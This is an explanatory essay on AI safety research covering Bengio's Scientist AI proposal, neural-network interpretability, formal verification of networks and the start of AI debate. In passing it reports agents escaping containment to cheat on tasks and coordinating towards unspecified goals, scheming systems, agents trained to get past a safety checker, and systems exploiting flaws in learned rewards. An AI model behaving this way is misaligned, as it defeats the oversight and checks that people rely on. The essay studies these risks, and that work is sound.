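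The other safeguard is a rule called consequence invariance, which forbids training from rewarding the system for anything its answers cause. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who predicts that his own team will lose, then plays badly to make the prediction come true. A system that learns only from a fixed set of past data gets no reward for influencing outcomes in this way. The rule would also stop developers from choosing between two versions by checking which one's forecasts came true after release. It therefore excludes RLHF and much of the trial-and-error learning that Gwern considered valuable.

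Before releasing an answer, the system estimates the chance of serious harm if it answers and if it stays silent, and withholds the answer if answering would raise that chance too much. In one of LawZero's examples, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The system estimates a 55% chance that they would, but also a 30% chance that saying so would lead to harm, so it gives no prediction.

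Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous system:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous systems, at any level of fit, among randomly initialised systems that fit the data about equally well. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance that training produces a dangerous system would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and C to be small because training never rewards those errors.

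Like other safety guarantees backed by proof, this one depends on substantial assumptions. A scheming system might be an easy way to fit training data full of human schemes. Rewriting the text is supposed to prevent this, but Bengio and colleagues list what the rewriting must achieve without giving a finished method. The bound also does not cover misuse, isolated honest mistakes or any agent built on top of the system.

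That last exclusion matters because a system that only answers questions is easily turned into one that acts. Somebody could ask Scientist AI which action would best achieve a goal, carry out the action, report the result and ask again. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged this in 2025 and called for technical, security and legal measures against it. A LessWrong commenter on *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* made the related objection that a network that rates chess moves becomes a chess player as soon as somebody treats its outputs as moves, with no change to the network itself. The objection is correct, so whether a model acts as an agent depends on the whole setup around it. But a system with no hidden goals of its own would still be safer to use in such a setup.

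### What LawZero has produced

Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero to build Scientist AI. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*, the nonprofit started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million more from Canada and Germany. Soltys (2026) reports in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that the money will pay for a Berlin office and a Canadian computing partnership.

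LawZero's published work so far is mostly theory. In late November 2026, its research page listed the 2025 proposal, a non-technical overview and one set of experiments. The experiments found that existing language models can detect when somebody has disturbed their internal activity, and can often identify the sentence where it happened. The finding is relevant to whether a model could detect that it is being trained, but the experiments did not test Scientist AI. Be Giant still described the system as under construction that month.

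### How the forecast has held up

For a while Karnofsky's picture looked accurate. The first popular chatbots displayed text and left users to decide how to use it, and they had acquired most of their knowledge by predicting a fixed collection of text. Developers then gave the same kind of model access to other software and let it run in a loop. By early 2025, Bengio and colleagues described generalist agents as the leading companies' main focus. *Aren't AIs just tools*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the same explanation as Gwern, that agents make business sense and users want them.

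Gwern was therefore right about the market, but less clearly right about learning. Prediction from fixed data went much further than his essay suggested, although developers now add a lot of reinforcement learning.

The success of agents has also created a use for systems that don't act. Bengio writes in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating* that in mid-2026 agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks and coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified. A company that runs agents therefore has some reason to pay for a checker it can trust. Amdahl's law is less of a problem for such a checker, because the slow part in Gwern's examples was a person and an AI checker works at computer speed.

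His argument about learning still applies. A checker has to predict what an agent's action will do, and if systems that never act learn more slowly, it may fall behind the agents it checks. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) gives agentic extensions, which go beyond pure prediction, as LawZero's current direction of research. Under that plan, ordinary code that people can inspect would choose the actions, and the predictor would veto the risky ones.

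### What would show that it works

A working Scientist AI would have to be accurate. Researchers could ask it about events after its training data ends and check whether those it rates 5% likely happen about 5% of the time. They would also need to compare it with an ordinary language model that used the same amount of computing power, because a large gap would support Gwern's argument.

Researchers could test whether a system separates claims from facts by planting a falsehood in its training data that many sources repeat and a few measurements contradict. The system should rate the falsehood as probably untrue while still predicting that people will repeat it.

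Hidden goals are harder to test for. Researchers could ask about events that a published forecast might influence, such as a run on a bank, and check whether the answers are skewed towards self-fulfilling forecasts. They could also train many small versions of the model from different random starting weights and look for coordinated errors about harm. That would reveal a common problem, but not one that occurs once in a million training runs.

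The most useful experiment would test the checker. Strong agents, some of them trained to get past it, would propose both harmless and harmful actions, and researchers would measure how many harmful actions it blocks at a given rate of false alarms. They would also run the same test on an ordinary language model. If the ordinary model did as well for less money, developers would have little reason to switch to Scientist AI, even if the theory behind it is correct.

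## Neural networks as black boxes, 2013–2021

Hidden goals would be easier to find if researchers could read them from a neural network's weights. In the 2010s the usual view was that nobody could, because a network is a black box, meaning that people can see its inputs and outputs but not what happens in between. But few well-known sceptics wrote that understanding a network was impossible. Most argued that it was unnecessary, or that the available explanations were bad.

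### "Cannot be explained" and "need not be explained"

The closest thing to an impossibility claim is a definition in Rudin (2018), *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, which defines a black box as either a secret model or "a function that is too complicated for any human to comprehend". Rudin wrote that deep networks tend to be too complicated, but did not argue that they would always remain so. She was writing about courts and hospitals, and wanted them to use simpler models.

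Others doubted that explanations were worth having. Peter Norvig, Google's research director, said in Sydney in June 2017 that people explain their own decisions badly. According to Computerworld's *Google's research chief questions value of 'Explainable AI'*, he said people decide first and then produce an explanation, which "may not be the true explanation". Axios' *The battle behind making machines more human-like* (2017) presented his speech as one side of a dispute among leading researchers. In December 2018 Geoffrey Hinton told *Wired* that it would be "a complete disaster" if regulators insisted on explanations of how AI systems work.

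The two sides debated at NIPS in 2017 (*Debate with Yann LeCun, Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana*). LeCun argued that interpretability was not necessary and that careful testing mattered more. One of his examples was aspirin, which people took for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Caruana's counterexample was a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) explains that the model rated patients with asthma as lower risk. They did die less often, but only because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have put patients with asthma in danger. Testing on past patients would not have exposed the problem, because the same pattern was in the test data.

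Norvig's comparison with people is a good argument against asking a system to justify itself, but a weaker one against examining the system. Researchers can record every number in a network, change any weight and run the network again, which nobody can do with a brain.

Norvig, Hinton and LeCun questioned the value of success, V in the inequality p × V > C, and said little about p. LeCun was not hostile to the goal. In December 2017, the month of the debate, he replied to a colleague who had compared machine learning to alchemy. *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* called understanding "a good thing" but argued that engineering has almost always come before theory. The doubts did not cut off funding or research either. The American defence research agency DARPA was running a programme on explainable AI, and Rudin complained of an "explosion" of such work, so "revival"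 fits this case only loosely.

### The supposed trade-off with accuracy

Many people believed that accurate models had to be hard to understand. DARPA illustrated the idea with a chart in which more accurate methods were harder to explain. Rudin pointed out that the chart had no units on its axes and was not based on data.

Her best evidence came from criminal justice. COMPAS, a commercial formula that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, takes more than 130 factors. A machine learning program produced a model that does about as well on data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for anyone who meets one of three conditions:

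- a man aged 18 to 20
- a person aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences
- a person with more than three earlier offences

The simple model is also harder to get wrong. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has about a 73% chance (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) of containing at least one mistake.

This is a strong case against COMPAS, but COMPAS is not a neural network. Experts designed it, and it is a black box mainly because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin accepted that deep learning brings major gains in computer vision, though she thought designers could make vision models partly interpretable without losing accuracy. No short list of rules can translate a document, so people who want to know what a large language model is doing cannot just switch to a simpler model.

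Lipton had already questioned the other half of the trade-off, the belief that simple kinds of model are easy to understand. He found that "interpretability" had no agreed meaning. It could mean that a person can follow the whole calculation, that each part has an intuitive meaning, that the training method is well understood, or only that someone can produce a helpful explanation afterwards. A linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, may have thousands of inputs and be harder to follow than a compact network. Its individual weights can also be misleading. For example, the weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model includes old age.

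Rudin's most general argument was that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". She defined an explanation as a second, simpler model that imitates the black box. If the imitation were perfect, she argued, people could use it instead, and the original would already have been interpretable. An imperfect imitation may misrepresent how the original makes its predictions. Suppose a model predicts arrests from age and criminal record, both of which are correlated with race in the data. An imitation could match most of its predictions with a rule based on race, which the original never uses. The argument is sound for imitations of a model's outputs, but it leaves open whether people can follow the calculations inside a trained network.

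### What a saliency map shows

For image networks, the most popular explanation was the saliency map, a picture that highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered to a decision. Karen Simonyan and colleagues at Oxford introduced a simple version in 2013. Backpropagation, which training uses to adjust the weights, can also continue back to the pixels, where it gives

map value for pixel i = change in the score ÷ a tiny change in pixel i

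The score here is the network's score for one label, such as "husky". If a network took only two pixels as input and computed the score as 3x₁ + 0.5x₂, its map would be (3, 0.5), so the first pixel would matter six times as much as the second.

Lipton warned in 2016 that a saliency map describes only one image, and that changing a single pixel might produce a very different map. Rudin added that the map shows which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. In her example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same for one photograph of a dog. Demonstrations of these methods usually showed only the map for the correct label, which hid the problem from readers.

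### The sanity checks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues ran the strongest experiment behind these doubts in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They reasoned that an explanation of what a network has learned should change if the network loses that learning. In the two-pixel example, replacing the weights with −1 and 2 changes the map from (3, 0.5) to (−1, 2), so a method that gave the same map both times could not be describing the network.

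In their first test, they took Inception v3, a network trained to classify photographs, and replaced its weights with random numbers block by block, starting at the output, until no learned weights remained. They drew new maps at each stage and ran the same test on smaller networks.

| Method | How it makes the map | Effect of random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Uses the formula above | Map changes |
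| GradCAM | Uses slopes at the last convolutional layer, not at the pixels | Map changes |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies each slope by the pixel's value | Outline stays, signs are scrambled |
| Integrated gradients | Averages slopes between a blank image and the real one, then multiplies by the difference | Outline stays, signs are scrambled |
| Guided Backpropagation | Sets negative slopes to zero on the way back | Almost no change |
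| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies GradCAM by Guided Backpropagation | Almost no change |

The second test used networks trained on shuffled labels, so that a picture of a 0 might carry the label 7. The networks memorised more than 95% of these labels but could only guess on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, as if the network had recognised it. A doctor who saw such a map over a scan might well trust a diagnosis no better than chance.

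Multiplying by the input explains some of these results. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are 0, and any slope times 0 is 0. The map therefore shows the shape of the digit whatever the network has learned. Maps can also show edges when the network's weights are random. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single layer of small filters and showed that the slope at a pixel depends only on which nearby filters are active. That pattern is constant across a plain area and changes at an edge. An ordinary edge detector, which uses no network, produced pictures strikingly similar to some of the maps.

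*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objected that some of the failures on these tests may be due more to the chosen tasks than to the methods. Passing also proves little, since a program that turned the weights into a meaningless pattern of dots would pass. Adebayo and colleagues offered their tests as a step towards better evaluation, "rather than a verdict on existing methods", but they showed that a convincing picture is not evidence of a correct explanation. Researchers still use the checks, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the weight test to its own maps.

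### From single decisions to the parts of a network

There was separate scepticism about what individual neurons compute, which the sanity checks did not examine. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) reported that many researchers doubted whether neurons stood for anything meaningful, and described a common belief that image networks recognise only textures. They found the disagreement "hard to pin down" because people had written down only part of it.

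Olah and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, turned from seeking a simple explanation of a whole network's behaviour to asking what would happen if researchers spent thousands of hours on individual neurons and weights, as biologists had done with cells. They studied InceptionV1, an older image network. According to the project's introduction in Distill, an online journal, the network has about 10,000 neurons, few enough that a group could hope to go through them one by one.

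A feature is a property that a neuron, or sometimes a combination of neurons, responds to. A circuit is a set of features and the weights between them. A claim about a circuit is much narrower than a claim about the whole network but easier to test, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will happen when they edit its weights.

### How InceptionV1 detects a curve

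Their clearest example is a family of ten neurons in an early layer, each of which responds to curves in a different orientation. InceptionV1 applies the same neurons at every position in an image. The weights from one earlier neuron to one curve neuron therefore form a 5 × 5 grid, with one weight for each nearby position. The main part of the circuit works like this:

1. The layer before contains simpler curve detectors, also in many orientations.
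2. A curve neuron has strong positive weights on the simpler detector with the same orientation. Within the grid, these weights lie along an arc, so the neuron checks for a matching piece of curve at each point of the arc.
3. It has negative weights on simpler detectors with the opposite orientation, so a curve that bends the other way lowers its sum.
4. The neuron passes on a positive sum and turns a negative one into zero.
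5. The next layer uses the result to detect circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes.

To see why this works, suppose the arc covers five positions, each match adds 1, each opposing piece subtracts 1, and the constant b is −2.5 (these numbers are invented). A full curve gives 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. A straight line that matches the arc at two positions gives 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, and a curve that bends the other way gives −5 − 2.5 = −7.5. Both negative results become zero.

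The arrangement of the weights suggests what the neuron does, but it could mislead, as the saliency maps did. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, therefore tested the neurons in several other ways. When they adjusted an image to make a neuron respond as strongly as possible, they got curves every time. When they rotated a photograph that activated one neuron, its response faded and the neuron for the next orientation responded instead. Simple drawings of curves produced responses up to 24 standard deviations above the average. Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing one neuron's responses to them, and that neuron had responded most strongly to images he labelled as curves.

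In the most convincing test, *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata and colleagues rebuilt the circuit from scratch, setting the weights of a small network by hand to follow the method they had inferred from InceptionV1. Its neurons responded to drawn curves of various sizes and orientations much as the originals did. Like the explanations Rudin describes, the hand-built network is an imitation, but it copies the mechanism as well as the output.

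Clear and imperfect curves, however, accounted for only 55% of the neuron's total output over the dataset. Cammarata and colleagues attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, and found subtle curves in many of the images that Cammarata had labelled as having none. Barely visible changes to a drawing could also shift a neuron's response by several standard deviations.

The researchers expected to spend a week on InceptionV1's family of curve-detecting neurons, but the work took months. If every ten neurons took three months, all of InceptionV1 would take 250 years. The researchers replied that a family's basic function is usually clear at a glance, and that only a full investigation takes so long. That is reasonable for a catalogue of neurons, but someone looking for a rare hidden behaviour may need the full investigation.

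### Circuits in language models

Some of the same researchers moved to Anthropic and applied the method to language models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) studied attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from earlier words to later ones. An induction head is an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If a text contains "The cat sat on the mat" and later "The cat", the head makes "sat" more likely to come next. In the simplest case, a head in one layer labels each word with the word before it, and the induction head in a later layer finds the word labelled "cat", which is "sat", and makes that word more likely.

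Other researchers have since tested whether these heads matter by switching off every induction head while models predicted artificial sequences (*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*, 2025). Models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance, while switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. A model with 3 billion weights became much worse but stayed above chance, so something else must also have helped. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) explains how training produces an induction head in a simplified model. The time this takes grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the time.

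These circuits show that a trained network's weights can be meaningful to people. They do not make the saliency maps that failed the sanity checks reliable, and Rudin's advice still makes sense wherever three rules predict as well as 130 factors. The black-box description also remains fair for whole systems. The introduction to Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, which collects the company's work in this area since 2021, still says of large language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally". One reason is that many neurons, unlike the curve detectors, respond to several unrelated things. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) calls these neurons a "significant barrier" to the original project.

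## Proving that an AI system is safe, 2017–2026

Researchers can prove something about a neural network without understanding how it works. A program can treat the network's weights as a large set of equations and check whether any permitted input produces a forbidden output, whereas researchers needed months to explain a few curve detectors. Critics have argued that this cannot make AI safe, citing one theorem about how long such checks can take and another about whether a general check can exist.

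### What a proof about a network establishes

The property that researchers prove most often is local robustness. Changes to a picture that are too small for a person to notice can make an image network mislabel it. A network is locally robust at an input x if

label(x′) = label(x) for every x′ in which no number differs from its counterpart in x by more than δ

Testing cannot prove that an AI system is safe, because there are too many possible inputs to check. A small colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. If each number can go up one step, go down one step or stay the same, that one picture has more than 10¹⁴⁰⁰ variants.

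*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved such properties for a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that warns unmanned aircraft about collisions. The prototype had 45 networks, each with 300 hidden neurons. The networks used the positions and speeds of two aircraft to choose one of five pieces of advice, such as "clear of conflict" or "strong left". Earlier tools had handled networks with only 10 to 20 hidden neurons.

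The Reluplex program proved that 42 of the networks never output "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with another aircraft directly ahead. It also found an input for which one network's output contradicted the lookup table it was meant to replace. The time needed to prove local robustness depended heavily on δ. At one test point, a proof took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 and about four hours for δ = 0.1.

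A local robustness proof covers only inputs near one chosen input. Katz and colleagues also tried to prove robustness for all inputs at once by comparing two copies of a network, but they succeeded only with small networks.

### Why the problem is NP-complete

The same paper proved that checking such properties is NP-complete for networks of ReLUs, the common neurons that pass on a positive sum and turn a negative one into zero. NP-complete problems are the hardest among those whose solutions are easy to check. Nobody knows a method that solves every case of even one of them in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A polynomial-time method for one would give polynomial-time methods for all of them.

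Here the problem is to decide whether an input exists that breaks the rule. If somebody proposes one, checking it is easy, because running the network once is enough. To show that finding one can be hard, Katz and colleagues translated another NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into networks. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate a clause:

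y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

The q's are the three terms of the clause, with "not C" entered as 1 − C, and y is 0 if all three are 0 and exactly 1 if at least one is 1. A network that adds up the y's for n clauses can output n only if some choice of 0s and 1s for the variables satisfies every clause, so a method that could quickly verify any network could also quickly solve any 3-SAT problem.

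### Why hardness did not end the work

The theorem concerns the worst case, such as a network built to encode a logic puzzle, and developers don't have to deploy such a network. Dijkstra gave a similar reply in 1977 to the theorems about very long proofs.

Each ReLU is either on (its sum is positive) or off. Once a verifier has fixed the state of every ReLU, only linear equations remain, which are easy to solve. With 300 ReLUs there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 10⁹⁰, which is too many to try. But Katz and colleagues found that after their program had fixed about 10% of the ReLUs, the equations often determined the rest.

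A verifier may also stop without a result on some networks, so the choice of network matters. A tool called Relusplitter rewrites a network into one that computes exactly the same outputs but is harder to verify. Developers can do the opposite and train networks that are easy to verify.

### Working out bounds by hand

Most modern verifiers start from a cheaper idea than solving equations. Interval bound propagation takes a range for each input and calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain each neuron's output. Consider a network with one input x and two hidden neurons:

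h₁ = max(0, x)
h₂ = max(0, −x)
output = h₁ + h₂

Suppose the output must stay below 3.5 whenever x lies between −1 and 3. The calculation has three steps:

1. The first neuron's sum is x, which lies between −1 and 3. Negative values become zero, so h₁ lies between 0 and 3.
2. The second neuron's sum is −x, which lies between −3 and 1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1.
3. Adding the two ranges puts the output between 0 and 4.

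This does not prove the property, because 4 is above 3.5. But the output can never reach 4, because that would require h₁ = 3, which happens only at x = 3, and h₂ = 1, which happens only at x = −1. Interval arithmetic bounds the two neurons separately, without accounting for the fact that both receive the same x. Splitting the range at zero fixes this.

| Range of x | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
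| −1 to 3 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 4 |
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 0 to 3 | 0 to 3 | 0 | 0 to 3 |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 to 1.5 |

The second and third rows together cover every permitted x, and both stay below 3.5, which proves the property. The last row needs no split because the range is small enough to fix the state of both neurons, which helps explain why proofs for a small δ need so much less computation.

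This splitting is called branch and bound. It always settles the question for a ReLU network eventually, but the number of pieces can double with each split. Better tools also replace plain ranges with bounds that are linear in the inputs, which keeps some of the information lost in step 3.

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee without analysing the network's internals. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter gave the standard version in 2019, which adds random noise to an input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the most common answer has probability at least p, where p is above one half, then no change to the input shorter than σ × Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, that distance is about 1.16. The guarantee covers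 the most common answer across the noisy copies, not the original network's answer. The method works for networks of any size, but it needs thousands of runs per input, and p has to be estimated from samples, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong.

### The scale of recent competitions

Researchers have compared neural network verifiers in an annual competition since 2020. Eight teams entered in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). Eleven entered in 2026, when the competition covered 3,618 verification problems (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built the second-place verifier, vibecheck, in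 two months with Claude Code.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | What the tools must prove |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advice to aircraft follows ten rules |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Tiny changes to a picture do not alter its label |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | The same, with 100 possible labels |
| VGGNet-16 | 138 million | Changes to between one and all 150,528 input values do not alter the label |

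These are the sizes of the problems set, and a tool may run out of time on many of them. Katz and colleagues used the same ACAS Xu networks. Some properties of those networks originally took days to check, and the organisers now allow 116 seconds for each property.

Transformers, the design behind large language models, are harder to verify. The networks in the transformer benchmark are deliberately shallow and narrow, and they label only about 60% of ordinary pictures correctly. GPT-3 is more than two million times larger than these networks.

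One benchmark concerns language and includes a small network that recognises when somebody is asking a chatbot whether it is a robot. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the verifier then proves that the network correctly labels every point in a box around some rephrasings. The proof does not cover the language model, and a new rephrasing could fall outside the box.

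Verifiers contain bugs too, so the organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a right one. They also test the verifiers on networks that encode 3-SAT problems with known answers, built in much the same way as those in the hardness proof.

### From a hard problem to an impossible one

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) draws a much broader conclusion from results like these. It argues that safe and highly capable AI faces fundamental barriers, one of which is that verifying safety is coNP-complete. CoNP-completeness is the counterpart of NP-completeness for questions about whether no bad input exists. According to the paper's plain-language summary, verifying that a powerful AI is safe could take longer than the age of the universe.

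The proof assumes a type of AI flexible enough to produce any pattern of yes and no answers on a large set of inputs, and a general verifier would have to handle all of these patterns. This argument has two gaps: a developer needs a proof for only one system, and can choose that system partly because it is easy to verify. Yao does accept that tools like Reluplex show promise for specific, bounded problems.

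The other gap is between "not polynomial" and "exponential". If P ≠ NP, as most experts believe, no polynomial-time method solves every case of a coNP-complete problem. But many growth rates lie between polynomial and exponential. Showing that the running time must grow exponentially requires a stronger assumption, and the best-known such assumption turned out to be false in October 2026.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

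Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) in 1999. It states that for some constant c above zero, every method for solving 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case. A stronger version, SETH, states that as the number of terms per clause grows, no method can stay significantly faster than trying all 2ⁿ combinations.

OpenAI announced a proof on 26 October 2026 that ETH is false, with a version in Lean. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). For any fixed k, the new algorithm's running time is, apart from a polynomial factor, at most

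2^(C × n × log log n / √(log n))

where C is a constant. The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below any fixed multiple of n. SETH implies ETH, so it is false too.

Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation, also formalised in Lean. An internal research version of Claude found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input.

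Many results had the form "if ETH is true, then this problem is hard". Computational Complexity gives three that lose their support:

- Clique, the problem of finding the largest group in a network of n people who all know one another, needs exponential time in n (from ETH).
- Finding such a group of a given size k takes a number of steps that grows roughly like a power of n proportional to k, so trying every group is close to the best possible method (from ETH).
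- Given n lists of zeros and ones, finding two that never have a 1 in the same place takes about n² steps, as comparing every pair does (from SETH).

All three statements may still be true. The proofs that derived them from ETH or SETH are still valid, but they start from a false assumption, so they no longer give any reason to believe the conclusions.

The proof of NP-completeness does not depend on ETH, because Katz and colleagues translated 3-SAT into networks, which works however long 3-SAT takes to solve. The new algorithm also takes much longer than polynomial time, so P ≠ NP remains open. Beame (2024), in *ETH, SETH and Fine-Grained Complexity, Lifting*, had described the exponential difficulty of such problems as a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, so it could be false even if P ≠ NP is true.

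The refutation does not make networks easier to verify either. Fortnow notes that it does not lead to a faster method for Subset Sum, the problem of deciding whether some of n given numbers add up to a target, because translating Subset Sum into 3-SAT adds too many variables. A network can add up weighted inputs, so Subset Sum is easy to write as a verification problem with one input per number. A method that verified every network in less than exponential time would be faster than the best known methods for Subset Sum, which take about 2^(n/2) steps.

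Even for 3-SAT, the gain is theoretical. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the algorithm's settings that it is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. The observable universe has only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms, so practical verifiers will run at the same speed as before, although nobody can now cite ETH as a reason they must be slow.

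### Rice's theorem and programs that come with a proof

The argument from undecidability is more sweeping, because it applies even with unlimited computing time. Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, states that no program can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Applied to safety, the proof is short:

1. Suppose a checker could correctly label every program as safe or unsafe.
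2. Take any harmless program P, and write a new program that runs P and then does something harmful.
3. The new program is safe exactly when P never finishes.
4. The checker could therefore determine whether any such P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in general.

Brcic and Yampolskiy call Rice's theorem, "within its assumptions", an ideal tool for proving limits on AI. They conclude that such results rule out a 100% guarantee of security. People sometimes shorten the argument to the claim that nobody can ever check whether an AI is safe.

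Rice's theorem does not support that shorter claim, because it concerns a checker that must handle every program. Developers can instead run only programs that come with a proof. George Necula and Peter Lee developed this idea in the 1990s as proof-carrying code. Whoever supplies a program also supplies a proof that it follows the rules, and the recipient's computer only has to check the proof, which is much easier than finding one. The computer also rejects safe programs that lack a proof, which is inconvenient but not dangerous. Rice's theorem might seem to rule out proofs like those Claude wrote for 123 software libraries.

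Rice's theorem does not apply to a single run of an ordinary neural network. Such a run has a fixed number of steps, so questions about it are decidable, though perhaps very slow to answer. An AI agent that runs in a loop, writes its own programs and stores notes is closer to the general case the theorem covers, but its developers can still restrict it, for example by stopping it after a set number of steps. Nobody knows whether a highly capable system can come with a useful proof of safety, and Rice's theorem does not settle the question.

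### World model, specification and verifier

In 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro turned this reply into a research programme. They argued in *Provably Safe Systems* that proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. A powerful AI, rather than people, would write the proofs. It would search for a program together with a proof that the program meets human requirements, and people would need to trust only the small proof checker. They hoped that mechanistic interpretability (explaining a network's behaviour by the computations inside it) could extract the algorithms a neural network had learned, so that an AI could rewrite them as ordinary code.

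In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Tegmark, Omohundro, Yoshua Bengio and Clark Barrett of the Reluplex team, set out a broader framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, including what is uncertain.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a certificate, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

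The guarantee can be a probability, such as

P(specification violated, according to the world model) ≤ 0.000001

Suppose an AI controls the power stations on an electricity grid. The world model would cover demand, the weather and equipment failures. The specification might require every line to stay below its maximum load, and the verifier would prove an upper limit on the chance of an overload. The AI could be a neural network that nobody understands, as long as a verified program checks each command before it reaches the grid.

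Proving that an AI system is safe goes well beyond proving local robustness, such as showing that tiny changes to a picture do not alter the label the system gives it. A local robustness proof needs almost no model of the world, but it also provides little evidence about whether anyone will get hurt.

### Objections about the physical world

Andrew Dickson set out the main objections in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He accepted that formal proofs work well for some software but doubted that they could protect against the AI threats that worry people most. A proof applies to symbols in a model, so it holds in the world only as far as the model matches the world. He thought no adequate model was in sight for many of the worst threats. For instance, proving that a DNA synthesizer will never produce a dangerous virus would require a model of what each sequence does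 inside a human body. Even with a perfect model, the proof would need measurements of the particular body or place, which nobody could collect in enough detail. He also doubted that advanced AI would solve these problems in time to help.

The first objection resembles Fetzer's point about physical computers and has the same answer, which is that engineers' models are useful without being exact. A model can allow for more possibilities than the world contains, like the intervals in the hand calculation, and a guarantee that covers them all will still hold. But if the model allows too many, the verifier can prove nothing, just as the range from 0 to 4 was too wide to prove that the output stays below 3.5.

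Dickson's argument is hard to answer when applied to the human body. Biologists cannot reliably predict a new virus's effects from its sequence, and a model cautious enough to allow for that uncertainty would forbid most useful research. Unlike a bridge, a capable AI trained to get results might also find the places where the model is wrong, much as systems trained on learned rewards find the flaws in those rewards. Guarantees therefore look most promising for systems that people designed and can measure, such as software, chips and perhaps electricity grids.

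The largest public test of the framework has been Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. Dalrymple designed the programme, and Bengio joined as its scientific director in 2024. The original plan was to develop shared tools for writing world models and specifications, train AI to use them, and demonstrate the results in areas such as energy. In late 2025 ARIA dropped its plan to fund a dedicated organisation for the AI work and focused more on the tools. This change seems sensible, since a general-purpose AI model wrote the library proofs of 2026. Better tools will make it easier to model a power grid, but engineers will still have to check the model against measurements of the grid.

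## Debate between AI systems, 2018–2026

Debate is a method for training AI on work that people have difficulty judging. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge, and the one that persuades the judge gets the reward. People have to judge the answers to most of what they ask of AI because nobody can write the exact specification that a formal proof needs, and judging becomes difficult once the work is beyond their understanding.

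### The game and the theorem behind it

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the rules:

1. Both systems see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
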